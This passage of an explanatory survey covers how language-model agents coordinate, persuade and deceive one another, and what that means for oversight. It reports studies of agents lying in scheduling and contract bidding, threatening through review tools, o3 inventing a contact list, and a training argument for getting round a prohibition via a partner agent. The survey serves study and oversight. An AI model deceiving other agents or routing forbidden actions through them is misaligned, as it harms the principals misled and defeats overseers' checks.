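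The recovery may be partly due to the game's short length. With a delay of 20 seconds, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, the retaliation after 40, and the response to that retaliation after 60, when the game is over. A longer game would leave time for chains of retaliation to form. The experiment also had only ten trials per delay, and every agent had the same personality, set to be very agreeable, careless and anxious. The drop at moderate delays is the safer finding, and it fits the theory of reciprocity.

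### Newer models in an open world

The orchard and the Prisoner's Dilemma have few kinds of action. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger world called ALEM, where three agents explore, mine, craft tools, trade and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target at the same time. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. The program reshuffles these requirements in every game, so a team can't rely on a memorised routine. The agents' interests conflict much less than in Concordia, and the main difficulty is acting together.

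At each step, an agent reads a description of its surroundings and returns one action. It can add a message to its teammates and a private note to itself. The researchers tested 13 models, none of them trained in this world. The table gives rewards at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum, for ordinary tasks and for tasks that need coordination.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination |
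|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Small networks trained here for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers, one game | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated about as well as networks that had trained in this world for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but collected less than a quarter as much coordination reward as Gemini, so skill at ordinary tasks evidently doesn't guarantee skill at coordination. GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more than any other model did, so it wasn't ignoring them.

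The human team reached its score in 455 steps, while a game can last 10,000. The team had designed the world and played only one game, but its result shows that much higher scores are possible. All 13 models predate the current generation, and they differed so much from each other that their average is a poor guide to how the latest models would do.

The results so far come from teams of three copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams, which is closer to meeting a stranger. They compared each mixed team with the average score of its three models when each played with its own copies. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than this baseline, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better at ordinary tasks. Adding a strong model didn't make its teammates coordinate well.

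Coordination also varied with the role each model played. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner; the comparison score was 11.9. The researchers suggest that different models may communicate differently and plan over different time horizons. Six teams are too few to settle this, but the contest's organisers had the same concern when they placed each agent with unfamiliar partners.

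### When talking takes time

In ALEM, an agent sends a message along with its action, so talking takes no time away from acting. In *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), agents also gather resources and craft tools, but each game has a limit on real time as well as on steps, so every second an agent spends thinking, talking or waiting for a reply leaves less time to act. One agent can gather wood alone, but coal requires two acting together and diamonds require three.

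The researchers compared silent teams with teams where a leader gave directions and with teams whose members spoke in a fixed order before acting. The table shows average scores over five games.

| Team | No talk | Leader | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 3 × GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |

Talk lowered the score in every case except one, where a leader helped six copies of the smaller model. Scores varied widely from game to game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drops for GPT-5.4 were large.

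Lost time explains only part of why agents scored lower when they talked. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 steps in silence and 68 with a leader, but their score per step also fell from 8.2 to 4.0. Talking did help them in one way, since they tried less often to collect something without the right tool. Yang and colleagues found that agents speaking in a fixed order tended to follow whoever had spoken first, which made them slow to move on to more valuable resources. A weaker leader sometimes gave workers jobs they had no tools for.

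### Repairing plans and learning rules

A team could save time by talking only when something is about to go wrong. Yang and colleagues built a program that does this in four steps:

1. Each agent commits to a plan and names the task it is for.
2. The program groups the agents by task and estimates whether each group will have enough members, with the right tools, in the right place at the right time.
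3. If it expects a failure, it opens a temporary channel for that group and tells the members which requirement they are about to miss. They can call in others.
4. The agents revise their plans, and the program leaves that task alone for a while.

In one game with three GPT-5.4-mini agents and a leader, the program intervened when the agents had plenty of wood but kept gathering more. The agents switched to making tools, then collected stone and later coal. The researchers report that the method improves success in both of the worlds they used, but they show its effect in detail only for this game. The method also depends on a program that contains the requirements of each task. Such a program is available in a game but often isn't elsewhere.

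*LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) has agents work out for themselves what goes wrong. Two agents do household jobs together in a simulated home, such as finding objects and putting them away. A language model reads the records of failed attempts and writes down why each one failed. In one, an agent kept asking its partner to put things on the table and never picked any up itself. The model then condenses these reasons into five general "laws", such as keeping accurate track of where things are. The researchers then train the model on successful attempts that obeyed the laws, with a line of reasoning for each action that cites a law.

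The laws raised the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points across four models in one simulated home and 6.8 in another, compared with the best earlier method for agents that talk. In the first home, Qwen-3-14B succeeded 64% of the time without talking, 70% with the best earlier method and 74% with the laws. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better without talking (62%) than with any method that let it talk, including the laws (57%).

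Changing the laws changed how often a model communicated. It chose to send a message in 92% of 100 test situations with the learned laws, but in only 19% when the researchers replaced "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action". An overseer could read and edit such rules to change how a team cooperates, although Zhou and colleagues warn that rules drawn from success at a task may still encourage unwanted behaviour. They trained and tested the agents on the same kinds of household job, so it is unclear whether the laws would help an agent work with a partner that had never learned them.

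### What talk adds

The best-supported benefit of messages is that they let agents share information. When Tessera and colleagues removed messages from ALEM, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma's from 8.8 to 3.8, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. Of Gemini's messages, 39% named a joint target, 41% gave a teammate something to do and 36% settled when to act. Such messages help agents that already want the same outcome.

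The evidence that talk creates commitments between agents is much weaker. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that communication is one of the strongest supports for human cooperation in social dilemmas, partly because people feel bound by promises and can renegotiate after a breakdown. The GPT-4 agents in the orchard rarely made agreements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, publicly announce what they would do in a one-round game and then choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and in most of those cases their reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

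That figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers, rather than the models, chose the announcements, and they used every possible one, including foolish ones. Three of the six games have two options and three have six. A model that ignored its announcement entirely would depart from it about half the time in the two-option games and five times in six in the six-option games, or about two thirds of the time if all the games count equally. The announcements thus seem to have influenced the models' choices, but not much. Each game had only one round and no penalty for departing from an announcement, so a player had nothing to lose by doing so.

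Talking can help agents coordinate even when they don't need information or promises from each other. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small models play ten-round games in pairs, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Mutual cooperation and average scores also rose with messages. In one of the games, Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so neither news of the partner's plans nor a promise should matter. Yet without messages, pairs of Qwen 2.5 agents often alternated together between cooperating and defecting, and across the four models messages reduced switching in Harmony by 43.5 percentage points.

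The messages seem to have made these small models steadier, perhaps because they had to state an intention before acting on it. The effect varied widely, and for Gemma 2 9B, the model from the Concordia Contest, it was only 14.5 points across all the games. Steadiness probably doesn't explain how messages help a stronger model. Without messages in ALEM, Gemini could still write plans in its private notes, but its coordination score fell by more than two thirds.

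## How strongly do current models persuade and deceive one another?

The agents in ALEM shared a goal, and messages helped them reach it. Assistants that work for different people often want different outcomes, so each has a reason to try to influence the other. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith and colleagues instructed six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to influence other models by persuasion, deception or coercion. Deception worked best by a wide margin. Assistants that used it got the meeting time they wanted in about 70% of runs, compared with 3% when they negotiated honestly.

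### Two assistants and one meeting

Two team leads in the same organisation need to meet for an hour, and each has an assistant that sees only that lead's calendar. In one pair of calendars, the first lead wants 11:00 and the second wants 13:00, but each already has an important meeting at the hour the other wants. Both are free at 09:00, and no other hour suits both. All 50 pairs of calendars have this structure, so a fair compromise always exists, and one side can get its first choice only if the other gives up a booked hour.

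Each assistant places a hold on one of eight hours and can move it during the conversation. The meeting goes ahead once the two holds match. If they still differ after 12 messages, there is no meeting. Neither assistant knows about this limit.

Smith and colleagues scored each run from the first assistant's side. It gets 1 if the meeting falls at its lead's preferred hour and 0.5 if it falls at another free hour. It gets 0 if its lead has to give up a booked hour or if there is no meeting at all. The second assistant always had the same instructions, while the first had one of four sets:

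- Baseline: ask for the preferred hour and describe the lead's preferences accurately.
- Persuasion: hold out for the preferred hour unless something really changes the picture, and make nothing up.
- Deception: hold out in the same way, with no need to stick to the truth.
- Coercion: hold out whatever happens, without arguing the merits or suggesting other hours. Two tools let the assistant file a review of the other team lead that managers can see, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which could lead to its suspension.

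| Instructions | Preferred hour (1) | Another free hour (0.5) | Booked hour or no deal (0) | No deal | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.511 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Persuasion won the preferred hour 13 times as often as honest negotiation did, yet the mean score stayed where it was. To see why, let w be the share of runs that score 1 and f the share that score 0. The rest score 0.5, so the mean is

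w + ½(1 − w − f) = ½ + ½(w − f).

A win scores half a point more than the compromise, and a failure scores half a point less. With persuasion, the win rate (w) is 0.363 and the failure rate (f) is 0.350, so gains and losses almost cancel. With deception, w is 0.697 and f is only 0.134.

Scoring the second assistant the same way gives a rough estimate of the second side's loss. The first lead's preferred hour is worth 0 to the second lead, so a pair earns about 1 point in total from a deal and nothing without one. By this measure, pairs earned about a third fewer points than in the baseline with persuasion and about an eighth fewer with deception. But with deception, the second side earned less than 0.1 points per run, down from nearly 0.5 in the baseline.

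Most of the failures under persuasion occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the second assistant. It offered the compromise in 94% of runs, but the first assistant usually rejected it, so 62% of these negotiations ended without a deal. The first assistant got its preferred hour in only 1%. In the same role, Gemma 4 31B gave up the hour in 47% of runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 62%.

In all 2,062 failed negotiations, across the three kinds of influence, the first assistant held on to its preferred hour until the end. The 2017 bargaining agents lost deals with people in much the same way. If the assistant had accepted the compromise whenever persuasion failed, and still won as often, it would have averaged about 0.68. The instruction to hold out therefore partly explains the poor score for persuasion.

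The deception prompt contained the same instruction, so comparing the two prompts shows the effect of permission to lie fairly directly. Wins almost doubled, and failed deals fell by more than half. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, wins rose from 1% to 53%. The task makes lying easy because neither assistant can see the other's calendar. If the first assistant says that its team lead is busy at 09:00, the only fair option seems to disappear.

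The coercion figures are not comparable with the others. These assistants could not concede, so nearly every deal they made was a win. Their conversations were also mistakenly stopped after 8 messages instead of 12, and every conversation that ended without a deal had reached this limit. Some might have ended in a win if they had continued. Models also differed in whether they would threaten at all. Across all the settings with coercion, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240.

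In another experiment between equals, two agents did research side by side and shared a forum. When one agent had a hidden instruction to redirect its partner, the share of runs in which the partner substantially changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. In settings where one agent reviewed another's requests, every model tested could get reviewers to approve more requests that they had grounds to reject.

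### Influence on request

All of these influencers had instructions to influence, so the results measure what models can do when asked, which may be very different from what they tend to do unasked. In the review settings, only 3.5% of baseline transcripts contained a false claim, which gives a hint about how models behave without such instructions.

The instructions also failed to separate persuasion from deception. The persuasion prompt forbade making things up, but 57% of persuasion transcripts in the review settings contained a false claim. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. It said yes in about a third of the persuasion transcripts where they had found a false claim, so the false claims in the rest may have been mistakes.

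However, admissions are a poor guide to intent because some models admit to false claims much more often than others. Among models told to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted its false claims 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. In the review settings, persuasion did not seem to depend on false claims, since its estimated effect was similar when transcripts containing them were excluded.

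The influencers may also have realised they were being tested, which could have made them more careful, or less careful because nothing real was at stake. All six are older than today's strongest models. The size of the effects varied so much between model pairs and tasks that no single number describes how persuasive a model is.

### Long messages and visible reasoning

Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) that a message can change a model's answer without good arguments. In their main test, they selected multiple-choice exam questions that a target model answered correctly. Another model then sent the target a message in favour of a wrong option, and the researchers counted how often the target switched to it.

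Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They can send either the finished message alone or the message with the thinking. Including the thinking raised the rate of switching by an average of 21 percentage points. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking with other text.

| What the persuader sent with its message | Targets that switched |
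|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Adding real reasoning to a message made it 19.5 points more effective, and adding padding made it 16 points more effective, so about four fifths of the benefit could come from length alone. Repeating the conclusion worked even better than real reasoning. Content still mattered in one way, because a message sent with another model's reasoning was less effective than the message alone. That reasoning may have contradicted the message.

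Strictly speaking, random tokens can't persuade anyone, because they contain no information or arguments. Targets that switched because of them are more like the fixed partners in LIGHT, whose actions the speaker elicited. In any system where models debate an answer, a model could therefore win by writing more.

Targets also switched less often when they reasoned before answering, by 3.4 points if they saw only the persuader's message and by 10.4 points if they saw its reasoning too. Weaker targets were easier to persuade, but using a stronger persuader made little difference. The scheduling results also varied greatly with the target, though they come from a different kind of task.

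These targets read a single message and could not question it. Several were small models, such as Llama 3 8B, and all are now old. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, and models can favor certain positions. Swapping the two changed the rates, but the differences between models stayed similar. The comparison between kinds of added text is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

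### Influence that others pass on

Zhao and colleagues also tested indirect persuasion, using chains in which a persuader convinces an intermediary, which then tries to convince the final target. In one chain on exam questions, the success rate fell from 54.2% with direct contact to 19.6% when Llama 3 8B was the intermediary. In one chain on matters of opinion, it rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%. The intermediary writes its own version of the argument, so a weak model may leave out the parts that made it convincing.

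Those intermediaries had been asked to persuade, but *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers agents that pass on a view without being asked to persuade anyone. It reports 4,400 simulations of social networks of 18 to 42 agents, with links copied from real Twitter networks. One agent argues for a policy statement, and in half of the runs a second agent argues against it. The others, which have no such task, read a limited feed over ten rounds and can post, comment, repost, quote or like.

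After each round, the researchers ask every ordinary agent how far it agrees with the statement. There are seven possible answers, and the researchers read off the probability pₖ that the model assigns to each. The agent's belief is

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. An agent that divides its probability equally between the fifth and seventh answers has a belief of 0.83.

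They then counted how often each agent had seen a persuader's own messages, and how often it had seen the persuader's position relayed by an ordinary agent that shared it. A regression estimated how much an agent's belief changed with each additional exposure. These are the results with two opposing persuaders:

| Model | Direct, in favour | Direct, against | Relayed, in favour | Relayed, against |
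|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.0055 | −0.0069 | −0.0003 | −0.0017 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.0042 | −0.0055 | +0.0004 | −0.0022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.0025 | −0.0037 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.0031 | −0.0050 | +0.0002 | −0.0053 |

Each direct message has a tiny effect, but an agent saw about 50 from each side. Over the whole run, their effects add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the statement and 0.22 to 0.32 away from it. Relayed messages against the statement add 0.015 to 0.053, usually far less than the persuader's own messages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, each relayed message against the statement was associated with about as large a change as a direct one. So agents can pass on a persuader's influence without being asked to persuade, although the evidence for relayed support is weak.

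The figures are associations and may not show cause and effect. An agent's place in the network determined both its starting belief and much of what it saw, so their effects are hard to separate. Another reason for caution is that, in the four sparser networks with a single persuader, seeing more of the persuader's messages did not predict a larger move towards it, although 69% to 83% of agents clearly moved that way.

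Extra messages may add little once an agent has seen a few. The design could also sustain a change once it begins, because each agent's prompt describes it as holding its most recently measured belief. An agent that shifts slightly in round two then reads in round three that it holds the new view.

With opposing persuaders, 58% of GPT-4o agents started near neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. On average, the groups ended close to the view that the same model gives when asked about the statement with no other context. The model's own leanings thus seem to have had more influence when persuaders competed.

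Agents seldom mentioned that their views had changed. Of the messages the researchers analysed, 12.4% softened an earlier position and 0.18% reversed one, so someone reading only the posts would have missed most of the change that the belief measurements showed.

Views can also spread without anyone being assigned to promote them. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election on a social platform with two candidates and 16 voters, using eight models. In some runs, agents began to demand "ink", which Bao takes to mean signed, written policy commitments, although their instructions did not contain this demand. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan, and eventually most messages were about ink. This resembles the conventions that groups of models form in naming games, except that "ink" also had some meaning.

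Bao also had a language model label the persuasion techniques in the messages. It found 125,254 uses of 25 techniques in 11 simulations, and appeals to credibility were the most common. These labels show that models write persuasively when they discuss politics, but not whether a message changed anyone's vote. A model that posted more also received more labels.

### Deception by instruction

An agent may deceive when its prompt tells it to, allows it to, or does not mention deception. Only the last case can show that competition alone can cause deception, and researchers must still check whether the agent was already deceptive before it began to compete.

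*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied agents prompted to deceive others in a simplified New York. 150 Blue agents try to reach a destination, while 100 Red agents earn money when Blue agents pass certain billboards. Blue agents don't know who is Red. The Red agents' prompt describes them as con artists and encourages them to lie.

All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. After each simulation, a larger model uses the records to write examples of good and bad behaviour, and each side trains on the examples for its own role. The training method, KTO, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each example. Compared with a reference copy of the model, it makes desirable behaviour more likely and undesirable behaviour less likely. The updated agents then return to the city, and the cycle repeats.

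The table compares the original Blue agents with the generation that passed the fewest billboards and the one that reached its destination most often.

| Blue agents | Original | Generation 8 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Reached the destination without passing one | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Followed a Red agent's suggestion to go to a billboard | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
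| Followed good advice from another Blue agent | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Blue agents hardly ever did what a Red agent had just suggested, yet about three quarters of them passed a billboard. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to pressure that builds over several meetings. Blue agents with more than one Red contact passed a billboard in 94.8% of cases, compared with 56.6% for those with only one.

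However, Blue agents that met no Red agent still passed a billboard 49.5% of the time, so much of the exposure was unrelated to persuasion. A Blue agent that wanders for longer also has more chances to meet Red agents and to pass billboards, so the number of meetings may matter less than it seems. The prompts for Blue agents didn't mention billboards, so they had little reason to avoid one on their route.

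Training made Blue agents slightly better at telling good advice from bad. They followed good advice 1.8 times as often as bad advice at first, and 2.3 times as often in generation 10. But they still ignored more than four fifths of the good advice. The changes from one generation to the next were also irregular. With 150 Blue agents per generation, a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance, and the best of the ten generations probably did well partly by luck.

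The Red agents did not appear to become more effective. The share of their encounters in which the Blue agent passed a billboard at some point in its journey fell from 95.7% to 93.0%. Because the Blue agents also trained and improved, the drop doesn't show whether the Red agents became better liars. The study mainly provides evidence about how Blue agents cope with agents instructed to lie, and little about how lying arises.

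### Deception with permission and without

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client chooses between them based on what they say. Each bidder has a private profile with its true abilities, costs and timetable. In one scenario, a clothing business needs an online shop within a tight budget and deadline. One bidder can meet only the budget and the other only the deadline, but either could lie and claim to meet both.

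There are 50 such scenarios. GPT-4o plays the client and also checks each statement against the bidder's private profile. Its judgments of which turns were deceptive closely matched those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some bidders were explicitly allowed to misrepresent themselves if this helped them win, while others were told only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. After a session, one of the two bidders learned whether it had won, read the client's feedback, and rewrote its strategy. The underlying network did not change. The table gives this bidder's averages over the six models, before and after the revision.

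| Measure | Permitted, before | Permitted, after | Not mentioned, before | Not mentioned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 7% | 41% | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 94% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns with a false claim | 67% | 76% | 48% | 63% |

Before any revision, and with no mention of deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. A request to win the client over and a profile that did not meet the client's needs were enough to prompt false claims, without the models first learning from success that lying might help.

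Revision then made deception somewhat more common. After revision, agents whose prompt did not mention deception made false claims in 63% of their turns, almost as often as agents permitted to deceive had at the start. They had no instructions to deceive more, so this is some evidence that learning from results can encourage lying.

It is less clear that lying made the agents win. The share of contracts won rose about sixfold, while false claims per session rose by only about a tenth. The agents may have learned to lie more effectively, but they may also have learned to write better proposals or answer the client's concerns. Permission to deceive had earlier raised the share of turns with a false claim from 48% to 67% but barely changed the win rate.

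Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The results before revision are identical to those Ying and colleagues report for single-message bids. With one message per session, false claims should appear in the same share of turns as of sessions, but on average they appear in 48% of turns and 88% of sessions. The two bidders' win rates in that setting also add up to no more than 16%, although the client was instructed to pick a winner. The changes go in the same direction for all six models when the prompt doesn't mention deception, but their size is uncertain.

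In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers steered the revision. They advised some agents to win by any means, including deception. They advised others to be the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. All the agents still had the original permission to deceive, so the second group's instructions conflicted.

Agents could win after either kind of advice. Gemini won every contract after the advice to be honest, and Kimi K2 won 90% after the advice to deceive. But Gemini and Kimi still made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after the advice to be honest, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely, although they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number to mean that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of false claims.

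They also tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario worked in nine others. After the advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen3-Max won in all nine. After the advice to be honest, Qwen3-Max won in 67%, compared with 11% to 22% for agents that did not revise their strategy. A lie such as "we can meet your deadline" works in almost any scenario, while an honest bidder has to find out which of its real strengths matters to a particular client.

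Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, such a strategy persists once most of a population uses it, because a few individuals that try something else do worse. Their experiment can't establish this because the bidder revised its strategy only once, and the researchers did not follow a population over many rounds to see whether honest bidders could spread.

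Lying to the client was also unusually safe, because the client never learned the truth about the winner and bidders had no later contract to lose. The watchman has the same advantage when he misleads an archer who never learns. A client that remembered late deliveries could stop believing promises about deadlines, and a bidder who told the same lie might then lose the next contract.

Reward training gives clearer evidence that rewarding success can favour deception, because researchers can follow one network through many updates. The small model in Trust-and-Split learned to misstate which hand wins, and the crewmates in *Among Us* learned to invent evidence, although nobody had told them to lie. But the greedy pairs in Trust-and-Split stayed honest because their messages changed nothing, so whether training favoured deception depended on how the listener responded to messages.

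## What follows for aligning and overseeing systems of many agents?

Training can teach an agent to get things done through other agents, including things it is not allowed to do or cannot do itself. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An agent often earns its reward when an outcome occurs, whoever brings it about.
2. Other agents change what they do in response to messages.
3. Training makes a message more likely if reward tends to follow it.

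Suppose an agent in an accounts department is allowed to prepare payments but not send them, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever a supplier gets paid. If it tries to send a payment itself, it succeeds 90% of the time but always incurs a penalty of 1, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A second agent is allowed to send payments and agrees to 30% of requests, so asking it has an expected reward of 0.3. Without the penalty, the first agent would learn to send payments itself. With the penalty, training favours asking, along with whatever wording gets the second agent to agree more often, even if the first agent has no desire to get round the rule.

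### How well the premises hold

The game engine in LIGHT-Quests gave the same reward whether the dragon took the egg or the knight handed it over. Some current training is similar. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) credits such training with much of the recent improvement in agents. A program that checks only whether software works would reward an agent equally whether it or another agent wrote the software. But developers can choose to reward only what the agent did itself, and an agent that trains alone has no other agent to ask for help.

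Partners respond to messages, but not reliably. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with six agents that had email accounts, file access and chat channels. One researcher asked two of the agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. A partner that keeps learning may also stop responding to messages, as the archer does when the watchman always raises the red flag.

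The evidence that training makes agents more likely to send messages that work comes mainly from small models, such as the bargaining agents and the model that learned to misstate the rules in Trust-and-Split. The gains were sometimes small. Agents in LIGHT-Quests that could only talk reached few of their goals, and the speaking reward in *Among Us* added much less than training the crewmates to listen. Newer, larger models influenced each other strongly in the scheduling task, but they had been told to.

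None of the experiments described so far tested whether a learning agent that is forbidden to take an action would learn to get an unrestricted partner to take it instead. The talk-only agents in LIGHT come closest, since they could not act and training made them better at getting a partner to act. It is reasonable to infer that capable models would learn to get around a prohibition this way, but these experiments do not show it.

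Reaching a goal through another agent is also often harmless. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent had learned to download research papers and explained its method to another, whose machine had no browser. The website blocked the second agent's machine, so the first agent suggested a different address, which worked. A request is a problem when it gets an agent something that its principal (the person or organisation it works for) has not authorised, or when it succeeds only because the other agent believes something false.

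### What a check on one agent misses

An overseer who checked the two accounts agents separately might find nothing wrong. The first only sent a message, and the second only made a payment it was allowed to make. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

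*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the same weakness in longer chains. Current models tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a misunderstanding or a request that is harmful only in context can pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it.

Agents can also mislead each other through files and other things they leave behind. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They each spent more than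 eight hours over four days searching for it, although people kept telling them there was no list. Someone who read only the chat could have missed how the file misled the agents.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals want different things. Two scheduling assistants can both serve their team leads faithfully and still fail to arrange a meeting.

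Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, even though the algorithms could not communicate with each other. The software did what each station wanted, but drivers paid more. This evidence comes from a real market, though the algorithms were not language models.

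Adding a second agent as a reviewer may help less than it seems. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, which covered more than 350 language models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Shapira and colleagues saw a related problem in two live agents, which correctly dismissed an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. But the agents had checked the claim by asking whoever controlled one of the allegedly stolen accounts, and they treated each other's agreement as confirmation.

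A group can also be safer than its members. The agent that had refused to move the file later warned the other, without being told to, that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. But the same openness can make a group less safe. Another agent in the study, also unprompted, passed on a set of rules that an outsider could change at will.

### When one agent speaks and another acts

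Suppose Ana runs a catering firm, and her agent orders supplies. Its developer trained it by rewarding on-time deliveries. It can place orders, but only Ana can pay deposits. Ben runs a warehouse, and his agent releases goods once a customer has paid a deposit. Ana's agent falsely tells Ben's agent that the deposit has been paid. Ben's agent sends food worth $8,000 without checking the bank account. Ana's event then falls through, she refuses to pay, and the food spoils.

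| Party | Contribution to the loss | In the party's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent, the speaker | Made the false claim | Could not release the goods |
| Ben's agent, the actor | Released the goods without checking | Acted on what it had been told |
| Ana | Let the agent order on her behalf | Never told it to lie |
| Ben | Let his agent rely on a customer's word | Did not know the claim was false |

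A common test of responsibility, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds on, is to ask how the outcome would change if an agent had acted differently. Ben would have kept his goods if Ana's agent had told the truth, and also if his own agent had checked the account. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this idea into a number. An agent's responsibility is

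1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this agent's choice alone decided the outcome. Here k is 0 for both agents, so both score 1. The scores do not divide the blame between them.

Suppose two of Ana's agents had made the false claim independently, and either message would have been enough. One agent's honesty would have changed the outcome only if the other had not lied either, so k is 1 and each scores ½. Ben's agent still scores 1. Adding a second liar halves the first liar's score, which makes sense if the score measures causation but would be an odd way to assign blame.

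Judging blame also requires knowing what each agent was supposed to do. *VerifyMAS* (2026) uses a language model to trace failures and instructs it not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless that agent's own action also contributed. Ben's agent did contribute. If Ben had made it responsible for checking the account, the agent failed; otherwise, the fault lies more with his instructions.

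*AUDITA* (2026) takes such duties into account when it assigns responsibility. Its tests used groups of agents that answered maths questions, with one agent solving the problem and another combining the results. The researchers planted faults and found that 138 of 145 bad outcomes involved both agents, though they had expected few failures to have joint causes. The set-up makes this likely, because the second agent always has a chance to catch the first one's mistake, but so does any agent that acts on another's word. Honest errors were the hard cases. If Ana's agent had misread a bank statement despite taking proper care, it would have breached no duty, but Ben would still have lost his goods.

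No court can fine or dismiss an agent, so in practice people and organisations have to answer for the loss. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a human operator may take the blame for a failure that he or she could not have prevented. An agent that directs others sees little of their reasoning, and the agents doing the work lack the wider context. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes the temptation to look for a human scapegoat, and compares the problem with assigning responsibility inside a company.

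The comparison with companies suggests assigning responsibility in advance. Ana could be responsible for what her agent claims, and Ben for how his agent uses the authority he gave it. Ana would then bear most of this loss, and Ben might bear some if the account was easy to check.

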